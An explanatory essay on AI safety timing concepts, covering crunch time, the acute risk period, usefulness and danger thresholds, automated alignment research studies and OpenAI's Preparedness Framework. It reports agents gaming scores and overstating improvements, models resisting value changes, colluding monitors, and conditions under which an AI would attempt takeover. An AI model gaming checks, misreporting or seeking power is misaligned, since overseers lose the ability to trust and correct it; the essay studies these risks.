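# Crunch time and the acute risk period: AI milestones defined by when choices matter most

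## What the two terms mean and where they come from

People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use "crunch time" and "the acute risk period" to name two stretches of time. Crunch time is the short period before the most critical AI systems arrive, when choices about AI matter more than they do earlier or later. The acute risk period is the time during which an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an equally permanent loss) is a real possibility that nothing has yet removed.

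Both terms concern when action will matter most, which a researcher needs to know when picking a project and a foundation needs to know when deciding when to spend its money. Most AI forecasts are instead about when human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), will arrive. The two dates can differ. Systems that fall well short of humans in most fields might still determine how things go if they are very good at building their successors. Or a human-level system might arrive with years left to make its successors safe.

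People also use "AGI" to mean different things. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy and later joined METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave an example in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In 2024 she was on a panel in New York, mostly with venture capitalists and technologists. The moderator described AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do and asked whether it was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight of the ten panellists raised their hands. But when he later asked whether AI would create or destroy more jobs over the following ten years, eight of the ten expected it to create more. When Cotra pressed some of them on this, they fell back on a weaker definition of AGI, which existing AI more or less meets. A researcher deciding what to do in 2027 would learn very little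 from that panel's forecast of "AGI by 2030".

### The basic concepts

Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to have the goals their developers intend. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes alignment techniques as ways to steer a system's "goals, drives, and values". A misaligned system has goals its developers did not intend, and it might act on them.

The outcome that worries people most about misalignment is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world and humans lose it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the philosopher's main argument, includes the premise that a superintelligence would be able to take control of any resources on earth, including humans. Whether it would want to is a separate premise. The whole case is open to dispute, and the Lawfare review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on extinction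 from AI calls the book's central thesis unproven. "Crunch time" and "the acute risk period" are therefore terms for people who think the danger is likely enough to plan for, even if they don't think it is certain.

Automated AI research means that AI systems do the work of an AI company's human researchers and engineers, such as writing code and running experiments. It covers only software. Cotra treats automating chip factories, and the machines that supply them, as a further step that would probably come later.

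An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability driven by AI systems that do AI research. Better systems do the research faster, which produces even better systems. As an illustration, Cotra says that progress expected over the next ten, twenty or thirty years might arrive in a year or two, or even six months.

Such a process might lead to superintelligence. *Letter from Utopia*, Fitch's interview with Bostrom, starts from Bostrom's working definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in practically every field, not just in chess or protein folding.

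### Crunch time

Bostrom titled the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) "Crunch time" and attached no dates to the phrase. The chapter is about choosing problems under a deadline, and it begins with the value of a discovery. A discovery lets people learn something sooner than they otherwise would have, so its value is the value of having the answer early, which can be small even when the answer is profound. Bostrom thought that early answers to much of pure mathematics and metaphysics would change little, and that a superintelligence or humans with enhanced minds would do the work better anyway. Those questions can wait, unlike the ones whose answers people need before an intelligence explosion.

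Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, summarised this in *Superintelligence 29* (2015) as a preference for time-sensitive problems over timeless ones. Bostrom also wanted problems where extra effort makes a large difference, and where a solution helps across a wide range of scenarios and moral views. Some technical problems do badly on the last criterion, because solving them would hasten machine intelligence more than it would help make it controllable. He thought two aims met the criteria best. One was strategic analysis, the search for ideas that could overturn current views of what is desirable. The other was building up a body of informed people and donors who could change direction as priorities became clearer.

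He also allowed that the intelligence explosion might be many decades away. In the book, crunch time therefore means roughly the whole period leading up to the explosion, starting from the time of reading.

Grace contrasted the chapter with the opinion of Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, who had told a journalist that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could do anything productive about it now. One member of the reading group thought this somewhat reasonable for technical work but objected that overpopulation on Mars would be easy to see coming, while the moment when work on AI safety becomes feasible might not be obvious and might come after it is too late. Bostrom's use of "crunch time" doesn't include a marker for when to start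 treating the problem as worth working on. The same commenter suggested that AI researchers commit to one in advance, such as a test of human-like performance.

By 2023 the phrase had a narrower meaning. In *Slowing AI*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) placed crunch time "shortly before critical models are deployed", where critical models are the dangerous ones that somebody needs to align. He noted that people often assert that time is more valuable then, and he gave several possible reasons. AI systems would be stronger and could help with safety research. Researchers would have a clearer idea of what the critical models look like and which problems matter. Governments and companies would be more aware of the risk and trying to act on it. Companies could also spend the extra resources needed to make a system aligned (the "alignment tax"), which nobody can do before there is a system to align.

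He also listed factors that could reduce people's leverage during crunch time. More people would be trying to influence AI, so each might matter less, and the world might be changing too fast to follow. He concluded that people broadly have more leverage during crunch time than before it, though this depends on the goal, and the size of the difference is unclear even for a particular goal. He added that many of the advantages depend on whether the people involved realise they are in crunch time.

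A definition that counts backwards from the critical model is hard to apply, because nobody can identify "shortly before" until that model turns up. Cotra avoids this difficulty by tying the start of crunch time to an event that measurements inside a company could reveal as it happens. In an interview recorded in October 2025 and published by 80,000 Hours in February 2026, she says crunch time begins when AI has "fully or almost fully automated R&D" at the leading AI company. It ends with a superintelligence that humans cannot control and that could easily take over the world. The end date remains a forecast. She thinks getting from the start to the end might take about twelve months by default, and Wiblin, who hosted the episode, writes "perhaps a year or less" in his summary.

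She gives two reasons for singling out this period. The first is that little time is left, so a project that needs five years is no use if only one remains. The second is that AI systems good at AI research can by then work on making AI good at other things, including things it had been bad at, such as defence against pandemics or moral philosophy. She sees crunch time as a period of opportunity as well as danger, in which the most important choice is how much AI labour goes to protection instead of further capability. She fears that a company with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very capable human workers might put only 100 of them on safety.

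Cotra sometimes departs from the strict definition. In the interview, she describes the early part of crunch time as the stage when AI systems are "just starting to automate a lot of AI R&D", which could be much earlier than near-full automation. She also says that crunch time "isn't 100% a special thing", and that nobody should wait for it before using AI for protection. Others use the phrase even more loosely. The Cognitive Revolution, another podcast, re-released the same conversation under the present-tense title *It's Crunch Time*. Two people who disagree about whether crunch time has begun may only be using different definitions of when it starts.

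### The acute risk period

The second term, "acute risk period", comes from a fundraising post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, which MIRI used to set out its view of the world's strategic situation. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. Humanity would need a stable period in which to build up knowledge and better judgement to work out what such a future looks like, and that period could begin only after the acute risk period ended.

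MIRI put the emergency first and the deep questions afterwards because of time pressure. If there is a serious risk that AGI will destroy humanity's future within decades, people have to respond quickly, and MIRI expected disaster if they also made permanent choices about the long-run future in a hurry. Bostrom had similarly deferred the eternal questions, but he left them to more competent successors rather than to a humanity with time to think.

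The post does not formally define the acute risk period. The term gets its meaning from the contrast with the stable period that should follow, and from what MIRI thought would end the acute period, a technology that mitigates the risk. This does not limit the period to months; MIRI was writing about decades, and the period could last longer if no such technology appears.

The acute risk period also does not end just because one danger has passed without harm; it lasts as long as someone can still build and release a dangerous system. In a discussion of *ai risk microdynamics survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter doubted that a proposed test would end the period, since people might distrust the results and could still deploy misaligned AGI. The commenter added that the first AGI might be too weak either to disempower humanity or to remove the danger, and that different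 systems could become powerful enough over the following days or years.

"Acute risk period" also has a much wider use, covering all of human history during which it is possible to destroy civilisation, whether through nuclear war or AGI. On this reading, the period began when nuclear arsenals became large enough to destroy civilisation, decades before language models became a concern. It ends only when humanity is mature enough, and has spread far enough across the stars, that no single act could destroy everyone. The definition therefore affects what counts as success. A technology that made it impossible to deploy misaligned AGI would end the acute risk period from AI, but the wider period would continue because nuclear arsenals would remain.

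### How the terms differ in scope

Crunch time is defined by how much choices matter, the acute risk period by how exposed we are to risk, and a third interval, the window, by what AI systems can do. The window opens at the usefulness threshold, the level of capability at which AI labour greatly speeds up work on making AI safe. It closes at the danger threshold, the level at which AI systems could disempower humanity despite the countermeasures in place, such as computer security and monitoring. The window exists only if AI reaches the usefulness threshold before the danger threshold. Cotra and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith both call it the "sweet spot".

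| Term | Starts when | Ends when | Defining question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crunch time (Cotra's use) | AI has almost fully automated AI research at the leading company | AI is beyond human control | When do choices count most? |
| Acute risk period (from AI) | An existential catastrophe from AI becomes a live possibility | Something removes the possibility, or the catastrophe happens | How long does the exposure last? |
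| The window | AI labour greatly speeds up safety work | AI systems could disempower humanity despite the countermeasures | When can AI help a great deal without yet being able to take over? |

Crunch time and the window largely overlap in Cotra's main scenario, but she also describes a case of crunch time without a window. AI systems might become extremely good at AI research and at nothing else, not even the safety research that most resembles it. A company would then know that it had about six months left, but it would have no useful AI labour during that time, until one of its narrow systems found a method that produced a general superintelligence.

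The window could also open before crunch time begins. Cotra mentioned that friends who do safety research were already getting large speed-ups from AI in late 2025, when humans still did most of the work. If such speed-ups become large enough well before AI nearly automates research, AI will reach the usefulness threshold before crunch time. The two periods can also end at different times. In a world with poor computer security and no monitoring, an AI system far short of superintelligence might be capable of a takeover, in which case the window would close months before the end of crunch time as Cotra defines it.

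The acute risk period differs more from the other two. If AI went from unremarkable to superintelligent within days or weeks, people would be exposed to the risk with little or no crunch time. Cotra grants that her plan would fail in that case, because people probably wouldn't notice in time. The acute risk period can also outlast crunch time. A leading company may get through crunch time and end up with an aligned system, but its competitors may still be able to build a misaligned one, and the acute risk period continues until something stops them. Crunch time can also end badly, at or near what other writers call the point of no return, after which people who want to reduce the risk can no longer do much about it.

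The distinction affects how one should judge a slowdown. Cotra would like the passage from automated research to vastly superhuman AI to take ten or twenty years instead of one. She wants capability to rise gradually throughout, because she thinks a long pause followed by a jump would be worse. Such a slowdown would give people a far longer crunch time to work in, but it would also lengthen the acute risk period unless the extra work ended the danger sooner.

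## When AI becomes useful for alignment research

The window opens when AI labour greatly speeds up work on making AI safe. A program that completes a researcher's code and a system that could replace a whole research group are both useful, but a lot of progress may lie between them, so it helps to distinguish four levels of usefulness.

| Level | What the AI does | What humans still do |
|---|---|---|
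| Assistant | Saves time on parts of a task, such as writing code | Plan the project and hold it together |
| Experimenter | Finds, tests and improves ways to reach a target that someone has set | Choose the problem and decide how to measure success |
| Independent researcher | Takes an open question, decides what evidence would settle it, does the work and draws conclusions | Pose the question and judge the answer |
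| Handover | Takes over safety research and the decisions that depend on it | Defer to the AI |

An AI assistant can do a large share of the tasks in alignment research without speeding up the research very much. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gives some evidence of this in *Alignment is not solved*. Over 2025, Anthropic's Claude models went from writing little of his colleagues' research code to writing almost all of it. Yet in an informal poll near the end of that year, managers of alignment teams were willing to give up only 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If a team's output is proportional to its size, those managers thought the tools raised output per person by roughly 11 to 33%.

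### Leike's minimal viable product

Leike gave an early description of the threshold in 2022, while working at OpenAI. He proposed that researchers aim for a "minimal viable product" for alignment, meaning an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems. The term comes from business, where it means the simplest version of a product that does its job.

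Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because machines work faster than people and can try many things in parallel. Leike also found it easier to recognise a promising idea than to come up with one, so researchers might generate a million ideas with a model and keep the best. The system would not have to be perfectly aligned either, since it could do this work without access to the open internet. He thought the main drawback was that a system able to speed up alignment research would probably be close to one that speeds up AI research even more, because the daily work is so similar.

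OpenAI made this its official plan in 2023. Its "Superalignment" team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, aimed to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years, according to the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team later collapsed, but the idea persisted. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that AI companies have in effect admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI improves itself.

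In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith defines "alignment MVP" more strictly than Leike, as a system that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Leike's definition requires only that the system accelerate the research, so AI could meet it long before it meets Carlsmith's.

Carlsmith argues for aiming at this milestone because it is no harder to reach than an aligned superintelligence. If humans could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP and use it to get there faster. Humans might also be able to build the MVP even if they could never align a superintelligence on their own. He acknowledges that both routes might fail, because research at the level of the best humans might not be enough, however much of it is done.

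Reaching expert level is also different from handover. An expert-level system could do research without waiting for anyone, while humans still followed the work and stepped in when they saw a problem. Handover happens only when humans no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research.

### Why some kinds of work come first

AI is likely to become useful first where people can quickly tell good work from bad. Developers can train a system directly on the results of a reliable check, or keep adjusting the system until its work passes.

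Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate is what he calls "number go up" research, where people only need to check whether some exact metric improved. Much AI capabilities research is like this, as is some alignment work, such as reducing how often a model cheats on its tasks. In what he calls normal science, people also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, but they can test their interpretations with more experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research they can't do either in time, so they have to rely on thinking and arguing. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate.

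The categories depend on how research can be checked, not on how much insight it takes. Relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions.

Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is normal science, and unusually convenient because researchers can look inside a model, change it at will, and run experiments at the speed of computers. Other parts are conceptual, such as working out how a future system might become dangerous or criticising a safety plan that nobody can test yet. Humans have a much weaker record of agreeing on such questions, so he expects AI-written answers to be harder to trust. On this view, AI would become useful for philosophy and policy later than for experiments, but he is not certain of the order. He already finds AI models decent at philosophy, better than most smart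 undergraduates, and feedback on an argument doesn't have to wait for laboratory results.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the research differently. He groups the design of benchmarks (standard tests of a model's behaviour) with conceptual work, although in practice it is closely connected to experiments and is often the hardest part of them. He can easily imagine AI automating the rest of empirical research but not benchmark design. AI would then be very good at raising a model's score on an alignment test but little help in checking whether the test measures alignment.

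Leike is more hopeful about measurement. He points out that several areas of alignment research already have usable metrics. In others, he says, researchers could write a marking scheme, let AI systems optimise for it, and fix the loopholes they find.

### Who can tell whether the research is good?

An AI system that can do excellent alignment research is of limited use if nobody can tell its good work from its bad work. Carlsmith describes several ways evaluation could fail even if the AI has no hostile intent. The AI might play to its judges' biases or cheat in a way that earns a good mark, or the judges might not know how to assess its output.

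People can judge research by examining the output or the process that produced it. With a human colleague they do both, since they usually have good reason to think the colleague is trying to get things right. They have less reason to assume this of an AI, so they must rely more on the output. AI can help them evaluate it, for instance by breaking a judgement into smaller ones or by debating a question in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that this works at every level of difficulty. A large team of people without training in physics would probably fail to assess new work in string theory, even with AI systems arguing both sides for them.

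When an AI's output is too hard to judge, the process that produced it matters more. Researchers can, for example, train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check. Good results give some evidence about how the model will do on problems that people can't check. This approach fails if the model is deliberately misleading its evaluators.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could go badly wrong even when no AI is trying to sabotage it. They focus on the final product of the research, an "overall safety assessment" that estimates the probability that the next AI system isn't pursuing a hidden objective. A company would use this estimate to decide whether to deploy the system.

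Two parts of such an assessment are especially hard to check. Researchers can't safely test a powerful system by giving it the chance to cause serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence and judge how much it shows. They also have to combine pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. Suppose three tests would each miss a misaligned system one time in ten. If the tests fail independently, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. But if they rest on the same mistaken assumption, they might all miss it one time in ten, and an assessment that treats them as independent would understate the chance of a miss by a factor of a hundred.

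Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so they are poor at checking each other's work. And AI may make errors that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as saving a test for scheming under a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier errors, but in alignment research a company might deploy a misaligned system before that happens.

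Leike agrees that this is a serious problem for superintelligence, but he thinks a human-level automated researcher largely avoids it. Alignment research is his field, so he expects that he and his colleagues can read and understand what such a system does. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that human judgement is systematically flawed on some of these tasks even when humans do the research. Leike's own experience gives their worry some support. His group spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria for success. He says they made little progress and that he doesn't really know why.

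The usefulness threshold therefore depends on what people can check as well as on what AI can do. The same model might be past it for experiments and well short of it for safety assessments. Better methods of checking would let AI reach the threshold sooner, even if its capabilities didn't improve. Carlsmith's preferred route relies on developing such methods. He would automate experimental work first and use it to test ways of judging conceptual work, for instance by planting subtle errors in philosophical arguments and seeing whether people can find them with AI help. He is cautiously optimistic that reaching an expert-level system will mostly require more of the experimental work researchers already do.

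Checking also limits the size of the speed-up. If humans must still spend a tenth of the original time on judgement (again an invented figure), a project can go at most ten times faster, however fast AI does the rest. Leike says that decisions requiring research taste, the sense of which questions and results matter, take only a very small part of his group's time, which suggests that the limit is high. But these decisions could take more time if AI produces far more results for people to judge.

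### Experiments with a fixed target

The best evidence of AI doing useful alignment research comes from problems whose solutions can be scored. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) presented an agent that reduced several safety failures in language models with little human help. A month later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described agents that outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

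*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) took this much further in August. The researchers chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip. It then got a score, shared the result with the other agents and tried again.

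Each method was scored by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. On a benchmark where 1 is perfect, a model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. This kept an agent from scoring well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the others. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents.

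The agents found working methods for all ten failures. Anthropic reports that the methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also improved results on the hidden benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with them did better than the untrained models in almost all of the longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans submitted one idea each time and couldn't see its score and improve it. Chen and colleagues add that the agents' result is inflated because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores,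 and that researchers at the leading companies might have done better than these paid participants.

The size of the agents' advantage on deception depends heavily on which human result they are compared with. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

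In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether agents do better when they start from a human's idea. They gave 30 runs one human proposal each and let 30 others choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that the agents didn't need an expert to choose a method for them. But the agents were not especially original, and on sycophancy, 98% of their attempts used a single known technique. Their advantage was being able to try many variations cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a human researcher.

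The researchers caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agents re-ran an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and none of the 39 produced a reported result. The monitor that checked for cheating was the same model as the agents, and Anthropic is only "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating.

The most important test for the window is whether a weaker AI can help align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, while the released model closed 72%. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one early study, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive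 further training on other tasks.

The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which is fairer because people had already identified each failure and built tests for it. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures may have no benchmark for an agent to use, and that some failures may show up only over days of work, which would make each attempt far slower.

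### Research with an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the fixed target. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it was trained on.

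Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then scored the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. They gave the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the project's collaborators. Nine of the eleven who answered a question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

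The agents ran into trouble when those hypotheses failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches on weak evidence within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. AI reviewers found many of the same flaws as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both had more than half of their model budget left.

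Two papers are a very small sample, and only the one on personas is close to alignment. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own approaches to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the second task went wrong in similar ways when it was repeated with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. The team plans further runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

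Later work is consistent with this. For *Into the Unknown* (October 2026), a benchmark, scientists proposed follow-ups to existing papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. AI agents readily produced papers that looked right, but none met the scientists' standard. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied agents that create benchmarks, found that humans are still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. That fits Cotton-Barratt's decision to group benchmark design with conceptual work.

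*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), which is based on records of agents' research, found that only 16 to 29% of the improvements agents claim are real. This matters for Leike's suggestion that models could make up for poor taste by trying many things, after which researchers would filter the findings and have models replicate the best ones. Filtering might still work when false claims are easy to expose, such as when an independent test gives a score, but it would be much harder for claims about whether a future system is safe.

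### Which levels AI has reached

AI is clearly useful as an assistant. It has also reached the experimenter level for common failures that people already know how to measure, at least in small models. For models near the frontier, the only evidence is one study with Sonnet 5, which is promising but too narrow to be conclusive.

None of the systems in these studies worked as an independent researcher to an expert standard. There is less evidence for this than for their success on fixed targets, and a better model or a better-designed agent could change it quickly. This shortcoming may also matter less than it seems. Leike argues that automating all the engineering would let his group do far more research even if humans still made the decisions that require taste. If he is right, AI could pass the usefulness threshold for finding and fixing known failures without being able to choose a good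 research question.

AI would be less help in deciding whether the fixes are enough, and handover depends on that decision. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, humans hand over primary responsibility only once AI outperforms them at every relevant alignment task, including assessing the next system. None of the 2026 experiments tested an AI on that kind of assessment, and a high score on benchmarks that humans chose is weak evidence that it would do the assessment well.

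## When AI becomes dangerous

Carlsmith defines the danger threshold as the point when AI systems have an option for disempowering humanity that has a non-trivial chance of success, given the countermeasures in place. The definition doesn't require that success be likely or that the systems be motivated to try. AI systems can do a lot of harm long before they cross this threshold.

Disempowerment means that all humans permanently lose their power against their will. Extinction is the classic example, but in a 2025 talk Carlsmith treated the loss of power as what matters.

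### Better defences move the threshold

On this definition, how capable an AI must be to be dangerous depends on its access and the defences against it. A system that can hack its way out of a company with poor security might fail to escape from one that monitors it closely and has fixed the flaws it would need to exploit. Better defences therefore let people use more capable AI before it becomes dangerous, and AI can help to build them. Carlsmith's examples include securing software, watching for rogue AI activity, detecting attempts to manipulate people, and developing vaccines and cheap diagnostic tests against biological attacks. The threshold can also fall, for instance if a company gives its models more access without improving its monitoring.

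Some of this defensive work has begun. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high severity. Mozilla has started releasing fixes. Once installed on a machine, each fix removes a flaw that a rogue AI system could have exploited there.

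Defences might not keep pace with AI all the way to superintelligence. In an essay on when to worry about AI seeking power, Carlsmith guesses that even the weakest superintelligence would easily break through today's best efforts to contain it. But he points out that slightly weaker AI systems will probably have spent time improving security and testing the monitoring before it arrives. People would then depend on those systems too, and an AI monitor that colludes with the system it should be watching is worse than no monitor.

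A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defining the threshold objected that a single line can't describe a world with many developers, because each has its own limit on what it can build safely and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had traded some subtlety for simplicity. The objection matters for estimating when AI will cross the threshold, because the first dangerous system might come from the company with the worst security instead of the one with the best model.

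### Past the threshold, safety depends on what AI systems choose

Carlsmith distinguishes between option control, where developers limit what a system can do, and motivation control, where they shape its motivations. Before the danger threshold, option control can be enough to prevent a takeover, because even a hostile system has no realistic way to carry one out. Past the threshold, in what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", people rely on AI systems not to take over when they could. He thinks people could still use AI for safety work there, provided they had first made enough progress on motivation control.

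Crossing the threshold therefore exposes humanity to the risk of a catastrophe but does not cause one. Carlsmith describes several conditions that a system would normally have to meet before it tried to seize power. It would have to make coherent plans and understand how power could help it. It would also have to care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful, since gaining power takes time. Finally, it would have to judge the attempt better than carrying on as normal.

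Whether attempting a takeover looks better to an AI system than continuing its ordinary work depends partly on the chance of success. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 100, its ordinary work at 60 and a failed attempt at 0 (all invented numbers), and picks the option with the higher average value. It would attempt a takeover only if it put its chance of success above 60%. If it valued failure at −100 instead, the chance would have to be above 80%. If success were certain, even a slight preference for taking over would be enough. Security is therefore still useful past the threshold, since a system might not attempt a takeover that would probably fail.

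Developers would also have to get a system's motivations right the first time, because they couldn't retrain one that had already taken over. AI companies already face a milder version of this problem whenever they give a model more access. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. Once people outside the company use the model for practical work, more depends on the model's own behavior.

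### Danger comes in degrees

Past the threshold, the danger from AI depends on how likely a takeover attempt is to succeed, how many routes to takeover are open, and how many systems would have to take part. The number of routes matters because a system may be unwilling to do certain things, such as lie or break into computers. If every route requires at least one of these things, that reluctance could protect people, but a system with many routes can pick one that avoids them.

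Much of the classic writing on AI risk focuses on the extreme case of one superintelligence that could take over easily and in many ways. Bostrom calls an advantage large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would have one if capability rose very quickly. But he thinks humanity has a better chance of avoiding that scenario than of avoiding one in which several AI systems could take over together.

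If a takeover requires several AI systems, people have more chances to prevent it. They can monitor communication between systems, or use systems from companies with different training methods, which are less likely to share the same flaw. Copies of one model could probably cooperate more easily, although each copy might seek power only for itself.

Humanity could also lose power to AI systems that aren't working together. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees. Humans now hold most of the power, although no single human took it from chimpanzees and humans never agreed on a plan to take it. But if AI systems went rogue separately over a long period, people might have time to deal with each one before the next went rogue.

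Smaller failures can come much earlier than takeover. A model might stop its developers from changing its values but have no way to escape or take over. Carlsmith calls this a "local" vulnerability, as opposed to a "global" one, which puts humanity's control at risk. Misuse is also likely to become a serious problem before takeover does. A person who wants to attack a power grid already has the motive and perhaps some of the means, so an AI system only has to supply the skills they lack.

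### Why the danger might peak

The risk from AI depends both on how capable AI is and on the "safety tax", the extra investment that developers need to make to keep a system safe. There is a case for thinking that this tax will rise and then fall, so the risk may not keep rising as AI becomes more capable.

The tax may be fairly low for the first systems about as capable as humans, because they would have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. Such a system would struggle to build an independent power base. Secretly setting up a rival AI company would take a huge amount of computing power. The system could try to steer a leading AI company from within, but it would have to stay hidden throughout, and the company could look for signs of interference.

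Systems that are mildly or moderately superintelligent would have more ways to cause a catastrophe, and people would still have little experience of aligning anything like them. At this stage AI might also be far better at capabilities research than at safety research, because it could be superhuman at some kinds of research and poor at others, and the results of capabilities research are easier to measure. Before this stage, humans limit the speed of both. After it, AI is probably good at both, and the balance depends mainly on how people divide the computing power.

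A strong superintelligence would be even more dangerous if it were misaligned, but aligning it might take fewer resources. Moderately superintelligent systems would have worked out much of the theory by then, and developers might know how to build minds that think safely by design and need little oversight. Governments and companies would probably also understand the danger better, which would make it easier for them to agree to devote resources to safety.

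The most dangerous period is then the one in which safety takes more effort than developers are willing to give it. To use invented numbers again, suppose that keeping AI safe takes 5% of a developer's effort at human level, 50% at moderate superintelligence and 10% at strong superintelligence, and that developers will devote no more than 20%. Safety would get too little effort only at moderate superintelligence. An agreement to devote 50% at that stage would fix this, and so would research that reduced the effort required to 20%.

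The rise in this account is easier to believe than the fall, because a new kind of AI could make the old safety methods obsolete. Some safety work also seems to need good philosophical judgement, which AI might be slow to develop. Even if safety does eventually take less effort, developers must first get through the period when it takes the most.

### How developers turn danger into thresholds

Developers test for particular capabilities that could lead to serious harm, rather than testing for takeover directly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas and sets two thresholds in each. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

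| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new attacks from a general goal |
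| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping this up for months |

High models need safeguards before release. Critical models need them during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

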